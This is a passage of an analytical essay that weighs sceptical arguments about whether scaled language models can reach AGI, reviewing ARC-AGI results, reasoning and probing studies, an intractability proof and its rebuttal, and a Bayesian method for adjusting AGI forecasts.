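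He graded his own predictions, but the score is believable. But most were predictions that something dramatic would not happen within a year. Someone who expected scaling to produce AGI in 2032 would have agreed with nearly all of them, so their success is weak evidence about whether scaling is enough.

Marcus went further, telling the writer Cal Newport that the technology behind AI agents would never deliver what companies had promised. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes how ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu, which was a fair picture of agents that year. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could operate a computer well enough to win a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after its training data ended. Menus are no longer the obstacle, though playing a card game is still very different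 from doing a job.

Riley's prediction that language models would only rearrange existing ideas has held up less well. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that within a couple of months AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and that formal proof-checking software confirmed them. These results could be called rearrangements of existing ideas only in a sense that also covers most published mathematics. Riley can still say that no model has replaced a scientific theory with a new one, the kind of change he meant when he cited Kuhn.

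### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, so it is directly relevant to the worry that language models only recall what they have read. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

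*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that making models larger barely raised scores for five years. As late as March 2026, models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. But OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 87.5 percent on it in December 2024, and ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sceptics were therefore right that pre-training alone would not be enough for this test, but any who expected language models to fail it altogether were wrong.

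o3's success had several explanations besides intelligence. It used far more computation than earlier contestants, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) puts its score at 53 percent once the budgets are comparable. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the puzzles give way to trying out huge numbers of combinations of known operations, which would not work in an open-ended world. There is also a striking result from the other direction. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it solved 44 percent of the public puzzles. It had never read a sentence, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-1 needs neither language nor general knowledge.

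The foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), people need about five minutes for an average puzzle, and o3 solved only 3 percent of the set in May of that year, compared with 53 percent of the older set at the same setting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) still cites scores below 20 percent as evidence that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are independent, but Google had by then reported 77 percent on the harder set for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

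Some of that gain may have come from practice. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the foundation's instructions don't specify which colour each digit stands for. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning included the test's correct colours for two digits, green for 3 and magenta for 6. The foundation concludes that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model's training. It also suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models had little left to work out.

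### Games without instructions

The foundation responded with a different kind of test, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the model plays simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares without being told the rules or the aim. It has to press keys or click on squares, see what changes, work out what counts as winning, and then win a series of harder levels.

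The score depends on how few moves the model needs. For each level,

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the model made and h is the human baseline. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 percent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. A total of 63 percent does not therefore mean that a model won 63 percent of the games. It could have won all of them with about 26 percent more moves than the baseline.

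| Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A set-up, or harness, is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long.

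In July, OpenAI had complained about the difference. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long records raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a higher score, but its objection is fair because it sells the model with those two settings.

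The 62.7 percent figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The 99.9 percent figure is better for judging what Astra can do as people would use it. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning turned off, far above its best result without the adapter, so memory made more difference than extra thinking.

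Human performance is a less clear standard than the slogan "humans can solve 100%" suggests. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it if at least two finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48 percent on the public games. On 96 percent of levels, Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, beat the median of the people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

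That is the best evidence so far against the claim that language models can only recall. ARC Prize acknowledges that the evidence is limited because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Astra also cost more than the human testers. Its cheaper and better-known run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the testers earned about $13 per game plus a $5 bonus for each one they completed.

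### Altered sums

Other researchers have changed familiar questions to test whether models are recalling the answers. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a collection that many models have probably seen in training, and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A pupil who can solve one version can solve the others, but most models did worse on the new versions.

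Scores fell most when a problem included an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size, but several models subtracted the five. Such remarks cut the weakest models' scores by as much as 65 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, a forerunner of o3, lost about 17 percent.

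Critics replied that much of the drop in accuracy after the numbers were changed could have been due to chance, and that some of the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. The result from the kiwi problem, which included an irrelevant number, is more convincing. However, the researchers did not test people on the same kind of problem, and people also learn at school to expect every number in a problem to matter.

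Models have since solved problems much harder than school ones. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, on problems written for the competition. Olympiad problems don't include irrelevant details like the one about the kiwis, so this is not an exact retest. But a system that could only adapt memorised solutions would have little chance of getting all six problems right.

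### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 another team at Apple, led by Parshin Shojaee, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with few disks, but beyond a certain number their success rate fell to zero. As they approached that number, they wrote less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help.

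Critics objected to how the team had scored the answers. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the models had to print every move, and that a tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, more than their output limit allowed. Some models detected this and stopped. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the team counted the models' answers to them as failures. When Lawsen asked the models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote one.

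Even without these faults, the score can collapse suddenly when ability doesn't, because mistakes compound as they do in LeCun's formula. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and one wrong move spoils the answer. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, however tall the tower, would therefore be much less likely to solve a tall tower than a short one.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
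|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

This cannot explain everything, because the models also failed river-crossing puzzles after only a few moves. They had probably seen far fewer of those puzzles in training, which gives some support to the view that their reasoning depends on familiarity. Still, a person would use a pencil or write a program to solve a twelve-disk tower rather than do it in their head, and the agents of 2026 do the same. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for patrolling guards when it encountered them.

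### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and two colleagues, raises a doubt about using human exams to test language models at all. A few questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, which the questions can rule out. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, correct answers to the same questions don't show that it understands the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and afterward agreed that the word did not rhyme.

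Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. After a correct definition, their failure rate was 0.55 when recognising examples and 0.40 when writing or editing them. The recognition rate is scaled so that 1 means no better than guessing, so in a yes-or-no task 0.55 corresponds to about 27 percent wrong answers. News reports that gave it as 55 percent overstated how often the models were wrong.

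The study didn't test people, and some students can also recite a definition without being able to apply it. Most of the models answered without long reasoning, and all are at least a generation out of date, so the percentages provide little evidence about models in late 2026. The warning about exams still holds, but it applies much less to tests such as METR's, where a model has to finish a job and can't succeed just by reciting the theory.

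### What researchers find inside the models

A model's good answers don't show how it arrived at them, so some researchers examine its internal activity. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from about 20 million games of Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The next move it produced was illegal only about once in 10,000 times. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first one's internal activity, and it was right about 98 percent of the time. When they altered that activity to represent a board on which a disc had changed colour, the first network produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

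The Othello result refutes the general claim that a system trained only to predict a sequence cannot form a model of the situation the sequence describes. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference, some of the network's states may even refer to squares on the board. But the result may not extend to models trained on ordinary text, because a list of moves determines an Othello board completely, while text leaves out much of what happens in, for example, a kitchen. The experiment also doesn't show whether the network thinks, if thought is understood as an inner condition, because a device such as a chess clock can keep track of a game without thinking.

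Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did something similar in 2023 with Llama 2, a text-only language model. They used a simple probe to estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the model's activity when it read the place's name. The estimates accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in location among places around the world. Other probes recovered dates for historical figures and works of art. The model evidently contains this information in a form that is easy to extract. It is less certain that the model uses the information to answer questions, because a probe can find a pattern that plays no part in the model's behaviour.

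Vafa and a different group of co-authors found the opposite case in 2024. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the networks learned to give valid directions nearly every time. A network with a coherent map should produce the same set of possible next turns after any two routes that end at the same junction, but these networks often did not. The researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' directions, and it included impossible streets and flyovers. When they closed about 1 percent of the streets, forcing small detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 67 percent.

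In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it produced a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one sample to another. Accurate prediction in familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence of a world model. But these were small networks trained on one narrow task, and those in the taxi study handled detours better when they were trained on routes that wandered at random. The variety of the training seems to matter at least as much as whether the task is prediction.

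Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use, often represented the rhyme word internally before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet. When they suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. So a system that produces one token at a time can plan a little way ahead, which counts against the broadest version of LeCun's objection about planning.

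Astra's notes from the ARC-AGI-3 games go further, and can be read without a probe. Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In the games where it could run code, it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is a world model in the practical sense that LeCun and Marcus care about, though Astra keeps part of it in text and code outside the network. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols, so the result partly supports his view, although he did not expect the language model to write the symbols.

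### Who moves the bar?

Defenders of language models accuse critics of inventing a new test every time a model passes the old one. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Scott Alexander writes that critics find trivial tasks a model fails, attribute the failures to a lack of true intelligence, and then find slightly less trivial tasks when a bigger model succeeds. In one of Marcus's examples from January 2020, GPT-2 added a trophy to two others and got five.

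In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, written more than three years after his first criticisms of GPT-2, Marcus argued that developers had fixed many individual mistakes but not their cause, the lack of a world model. He offered new word problems that the models still got wrong. But his argument is weakened by how much harder failures have become to find. A critic could find one in 2020 with a sum for a five-year-old, but in 2026 needs a task that takes a professional many hours. Even if the underlying fault never goes away, it becomes less of an obstacle each year if it shows up only in harder and harder tasks.

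Critics' tests can also be poor. In 2020 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti reported that GPT-3 had failed three tests. They took this as a reminder that seeing general intelligence in GPT-3 was "merely uninformed science fiction", but Blunt found significant flaws in the tests in *Imitating Imitation*.

Critics counter that developers train their models to pass whatever test the critics publish. The colours in Gemini's reasoning support this charge, as does the record of ARC-AGI-1, on which competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations over four years, enough to tune a system to the hidden puzzles. The foundation therefore keeps 110 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games private and deliberately makes them unlike the public ones. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a developer can still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format.

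Supporters of scaling have also changed their claim. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. Many of the successes since then came from methods other than pre-training. People who now call those methods scaling are defending a broader claim than the one they made in 2020, and those successes do not refute Marcus's narrower claim about pure scaling.

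Critics may change their standard after seeing a test result, and developers may have trained the model for that same test. Critics can avoid the first charge by saying in advance which result would change their minds. Developers can avoid the second by letting outsiders test a finished model on tasks it has never seen.

### Weaknesses in late 2026

Language models still learn very little from experience after release. Developers fix the parameters before customers use the model, so it loses whatever it works out during use unless software saves a record. Much can depend on that record even within one short game, as the gap between scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 shows. Notes and summaries were enough for that test, but nobody has shown that they are enough for a job in which an employee builds up years of knowledge about clients and colleagues.

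Models are becoming more reliable but remain unreliable on long tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents, working alone, failed at most research tasks that would take a person half a day. Newer models are not always more reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197*, published in December, that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but other systems with uneven abilities have shown a similar pattern.

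AI is furthest behind in physical work. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* includes LeCun's 2024 question of why models that can pass the bar exam cannot learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or clear a table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. His question still applies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. This is real factory work, but the system still failed 40 times in every 1,000 attempts at one repeated task, in a place arranged to suit it.

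All three weaknesses are compatible with the objections from meaning and thought, but equally compatible with more mundane explanations, such as fixed parameters, accumulating mistakes and a shortage of data from robots.

### The tally

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| No model trained purely on text will add three and five (Bender and Koller) | Failed in 2020 |
| No text-trained model will know that an object moves with its table (LeCun) | Failed within about a year |
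| People will stay ahead of AI in the number of moves they need in new games (ARC Prize) | Failed in September 2026 |
| Language models will only rearrange old ideas (Riley) | Failed for mathematical proofs, open for new theories |
| Pre-training alone will not solve ARC-AGI-1 (Chollet) | Held as of March 2026 |
| No AGI in 2025 (Marcus) | Held under every demanding definition |
| Agents built on language models will never deliver what companies promised (Marcus) | Open |
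| Language models will be largely obsolete within five years (LeCun) | Too early to score |
| Running a program is not enough for understanding (Searle) | Predicted nothing |
| Meaning requires consciousness (Masi) | Predicted nothing |

The claims that failed most clearly were that text does not contain enough information to learn some simple piece of knowledge. Those that held were about either a short period or one training method.

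## Putting the objections into a forecast

An objection can leave a forecast date unchanged, delay it, rule out AGI, or change which event is being forecast. A reader has to work out which applies before changing the forecast.

### Four effects on a date

Searle's argument is no reason to change a forecast of how machines will behave, because it does not imply that a machine will fail at any task. Someone who accepts the argument can still forecast that AGI, defined by behaviour, will arrive in 2032.

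An objection can justify a later forecast if it identifies something researchers still have to invent. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) traces the uneven abilities of current models to a missing training signal. Some brain functions, such as lifelong learning, memory for past events and monitoring one's own thinking, shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. The paper proposes research to fill this gap, so its authors evidently think it can be filled. They also argue that existing benchmarks mostly test what models have already mastered, which is a reason to add time to any date extrapolated from test scores. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, likewise thinks there is far more to intelligence than language, but he expects language to go "pretty far" when combined with probabilistic programs, which represent uncertain knowledge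 as computer code.

A missing invention causes a delay only if it arrives after the trend would have reached the threshold. Suppose the trend would reach the threshold in 2032. If researchers have the invention working by 2030, the date stays at 2032. If they need ten years of research and finish in 2036, the delay is four years rather than ten, because the trend continues while they work.

A ceiling on a kind of system means that nobody can ever supply what it lacks. LeCun puts a ceiling on language models but expects other designs to get past it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) puts one on every system that learns human-like intelligence from data, a category that includes almost everything companies are now building.

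Finally, an objection can change which event is being forecast. Masi's view that meaning requires consciousness doesn't affect when machines will be able to do office work. Someone who concludes from it that AGI must be conscious is predicting a different event and needs a new forecast for it, but the date for the original event stays the same.

### An objection that favours an early date

Someone who believes that intelligence needs grounding can still forecast that AGI might arrive soon. Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does need grounding, but that a digital environment can provide it. They cite Toolformer, a 2023 model that taught itself to use software tools, and training methods in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. They report that this kind of interaction significantly improves performance. If they are right, companies that train agents with tools are already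 providing the grounding that critics said was missing, and will provide more as they scale up.

Two people who agree that grounding is necessary can therefore disagree about the date. One thinks grounding requires a robot body and adds years for progress in robotics, while the other thinks a web browser and a file system are enough for office work and adds no time. Both should add time for physical work such as nursing. Models' better results with tools are only weak evidence for the second view, since a calculator improves a model's answers whether or not it grounds any of the model's words.

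### Weighing the two possibilities

Most people are unsure whether scaling is enough, and a simple formula lets them say how unsure. Let s be the probability that scaling, with incremental improvements, is sufficient for AGI. Then the chance of AGI by year t is

P(t) = s · A(t) + (1 − s) · B(t)

where A(t) is the chance of AGI by that year if scaling suffices and B(t) is the chance if it does not. B is usually above zero, because somebody might find the missing method in time.

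Suppose, purely for illustration, that A is 60 percent and B is 5 percent for 2030. A forecaster with s at 0.7 gets

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

or 43.5 percent. With s at 0.24, the result is about 18 percent.

In the AAAI survey, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't mean the probability that it will is 0.24, because the survey figure is a share of respondents. If the doubters on average gave scaling a 20 percent chance and everyone else gave it 80 percent, the average would be 0.34, and the forecast for 2030 would be 24 percent.

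The next table varies one input at a time, again using illustrative numbers. The starting values for 2030 are s = 0.5, A = 60 percent and B = 5 percent, which give 32.5 percent. For 2045 they are s = 0.5, A = 90 percent and B = 50 percent, which give 70 percent.

| Year | Input varied | From | To | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | s | 0.24 | 0.7 | 18% to 44% |
| 2030 | A | 30% | 80% | 18% to 43% |
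| 2030 | B | 1% | 15% | 31% to 38% |
| 2045 | s | 0.24 | 0.7 | 60% to 78% |
| 2045 | A | 80% | 97% | 65% to 74% |
| 2045 | B | 10% | 80% | 50% to 85% |

For 2030, s and A matter about equally. A covers everything that would still be uncertain if scaling were enough, including the definition of AGI and how far other kinds of work lag behind software, so an argument about meaning settles at most half the question. For 2045, B matters most, because the forecast then depends more on how long it would take to develop a replacement for today's methods than on whether those methods suffice. The debate about meaning has produced very little evidence on how long that would take.

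### Updating after a test

A test result should change s only if it was more likely under one possibility than the other. Suppose a forecaster starts with s at 0.5 and decides that a model had an 80 percent chance of passing some test if scaling suffices, and a 30 percent chance if it does not. These are illustrations too. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives

new s = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

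and the forecast for 2030 rises from 32.5 to 45 percent. If the model fails, s drops to about 0.22 and the forecast to 17 percent. Someone who would raise the estimate after a pass has to lower it after a failure.

The 30 percent chance of passing even if scaling is not enough deserves the most scrutiny. If the developers could have trained their model on thousands of similar puzzles, that chance might have been 70 percent, and the pass would raise s only to 0.53. If the task was entirely new and the chance was 10 percent, the pass would raise s to 0.89. Passing a private test is therefore much stronger evidence than passing a published one.

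A second pass adds less evidence when the two tests are related. Passing two independent tests, each with pass probabilities of 80 and 30 percent, would raise s from 0.5 to 0.88. But if the second test is nearly a copy of the first, a model that passed one would almost certainly pass the other, so s should stay at about 0.73, its value after the first pass.

It helps to choose a test before anyone knows the result, as Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments do. They suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems either complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Both are good tests of whether the trend in software is continuing, but a forecaster could learn little from them about work with patients or electrical wiring, where the doubts about grounding are most plausible.

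### A claimed proof that AGI is out of reach

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved mathematically that learning human-like intelligence is intractable, meaning that as situations get more complex, the resources needed grow so fast that no real computer could supply them. If they are right, s is zero and AGI could come only from methods that do not learn from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. She can draw flawless examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any machine learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her program only has to do slightly better than chance, and she doesn't have to succeed every time. If each situation is described by n bits, the program must beat chance by at least 1/n^d, where d is a fixed number. With n = 100 and d = 2, an advantage of 0.01 percentage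 points is enough.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. There is a known puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides examples from some source and a promise that one of two things is true: either a small, fast program predicts the answers perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.
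3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on the puzzle's examples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If the best program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second.
4. That would be a fast solution to an intractable puzzle, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind. They say the same of systems built for a single broad ability, such as language or reasoning, and they regard current models as decoys.

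The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the flaw in the third step. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he explains that the examples in that step come from the puzzle, while Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on examples of human behaviour, so it might not work on the puzzle. The proof is valid if her method must learn from any source, but then it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known for decades.

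Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A person playing chess, for example, follows the rules, and that alone excludes most conceivable sequences of moves. Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, the same steps prove that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which machines have been doing since 2012. The steps would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

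People have drawn the wrong conclusions from similar theorems before about what is practical. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses Blum and Rivest's proof (1992) that deciding whether any setting of the weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network of three units. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every problem of that kind. Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of parameters, because the theorem is about the worst case and their data are not the worst case. The theorem does support a narrower warning, that training may fail to find the right weights even if they exist.

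According to Guerzhoy, a repaired proof would have to define human behaviour mathematically and deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some solutions over others, since a well-chosen bias can make an otherwise hopeless search easy. Messages encrypted with a secret random key are a part of human behaviour that no machine can learn to predict, but they would not support such a proof, because another person without the key could not predict them either and no definition of AGI requires predicting them.

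He does not claim to have proved the opposite. The theorem leaves open whether learning human behaviour is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, even if corrected, also could not by itself support a claim about the next few decades. Language models already predict the next token of human writing thousands of times better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues can fairly answer that success on simple cases doesn't refute their theorem, which is about how the required computation grows as situations become more complex. But a theorem of this kind doesn't establish where the simple cases end, so it wouldn't show that the computation becomes infeasible before machines can do an accountant's job.

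Van Rooij's public position has become firmer since then. In 2026, Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quoted her as saying that AI systems can "never" be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition. Guerzhoy's objection also applies to that claim if the claim relies on the same proof.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue for a ceiling on different grounds. They hold that no model we can build will capture the behaviour of complex systems such as people and their surroundings, partly because the past of these systems is a poor guide to their future. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, citing leaked test questions, badly made tests and developers who optimise for the score. The complaint about benchmarks is often justified, but it does not apply to results such as mathematical proofs that software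 has verified. The main argument sets too high a standard for machines, because AGI only has to do as well as people, who work in the same unpredictable surroundings without an accurate model of them.

When someone claims that language models have a ceiling, a forecaster can ask what kind of limit they mean. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts the possible answers: no program could do the task, a program would take too long, a machine could not learn it, the model's design could not represent it, or the question rests on a category error. If another design avoids a limit, that limit delays AGI but doesn't prevent it. A category error, such as calling a machine intelligent when the word only applies to living things, changes what is being forecast.

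A forecast can give partial weight to the possibility of an absolute ceiling. If c is the probability that some argument for such a ceiling is right, and the other estimates assume that none is, the forecast becomes (1 − c) · P(t). Setting c at 5 percent lowers a forecast of 43.5 percent to about 41 percent.

### Mistakes in combining the evidence

The most common mistake is probably to count the same doubt twice. The expert panel's answers imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Panellists who doubt that scaling is enough have presumably already given lower chances because of it, so the 40 percent is an estimate of P, the final result. Multiplying it by 0.24, from the AAAI survey, would give 10 percent but count that doubt again. A date found by extending METR's trend to a threshold is closer to an estimate of A and does need to be discounted once, because it assumes the trend leads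 all the way there.

Another mistake is to read "scaling is not enough" as "never", which amounts to setting B at zero for all time. Doing so makes little difference to a forecast for 2030, but with the illustrative figures for 2045 and s at 0.24, it lowers the chance of AGI from 60 to 22 percent. Few sceptics would accept that reading. 80,000 Hours notes that even many of them now concede AGI could arrive within 20 years.

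People also change the definition after a success. Suppose a critic said in 2025 that a general system must be able to learn an unfamiliar game without instructions, then responded to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 by adding that such a system must also be conscious. The critic may have good reasons to care about consciousness, but the original prediction still failed and s should still go up. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to making this mistake in general when they write that people who find their AI very human-like are not testing it "critically enough". If every success only shows that the test was too easy, successes and failures are each equally likely whether Van Rooij and colleagues are right or wrong, so they could not count failures in their favour.

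Enthusiasts make the opposite error when they infer understanding from a score. A small network solved 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but hardly anyone would say it understood much. *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* (2026) uses two case studies to argue that researchers should judge AI systems on more than accuracy. To forecast behaviour, forecasters need to know whether a system with a given score will also succeed at work the test did not cover, not whether it understands.

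### Forecasters who show how they weigh it

The formula makes several public forecasts easier to compare. LeCun puts s close to zero for language models, yet his date for human-level AI implies a high B by the mid-2030s. Hassabis and Karpathy name similar gaps in current models, but their dates are six or seven years apart. They disagree about B if filling those gaps takes a new method, and about A if incremental improvements are enough. All three could be right about what is missing and still be wrong about their dates.

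In its review, 80,000 Hours gives some weight to each of five groups of people instead of weighing hypotheses. The groups' dates for a 25 percent chance of AGI range from 2026 (company leaders) to 2047 (superforecasters surveyed in 2022). 80,000 Hours concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility but that many experts expect it to take much longer. Weighing groups avoids counting doubts about scaling twice, since each group's date already includes them. But a reader who changes their mind about grounding cannot tell which part of the conclusion to change.

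Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is a good example of updating a forecast in public. It describes how very fast progress might have produced a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, through much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Progress had been somewhat faster than in earlier years, but there had been no very large jump, and the post concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. Claude Opus 4.6 then passed eight hours within about six months. A forecaster who had used the same test should have raised the probability part of the way back in February 2026, because reaching eight hours late is still more likely if scaling works than if it does not.
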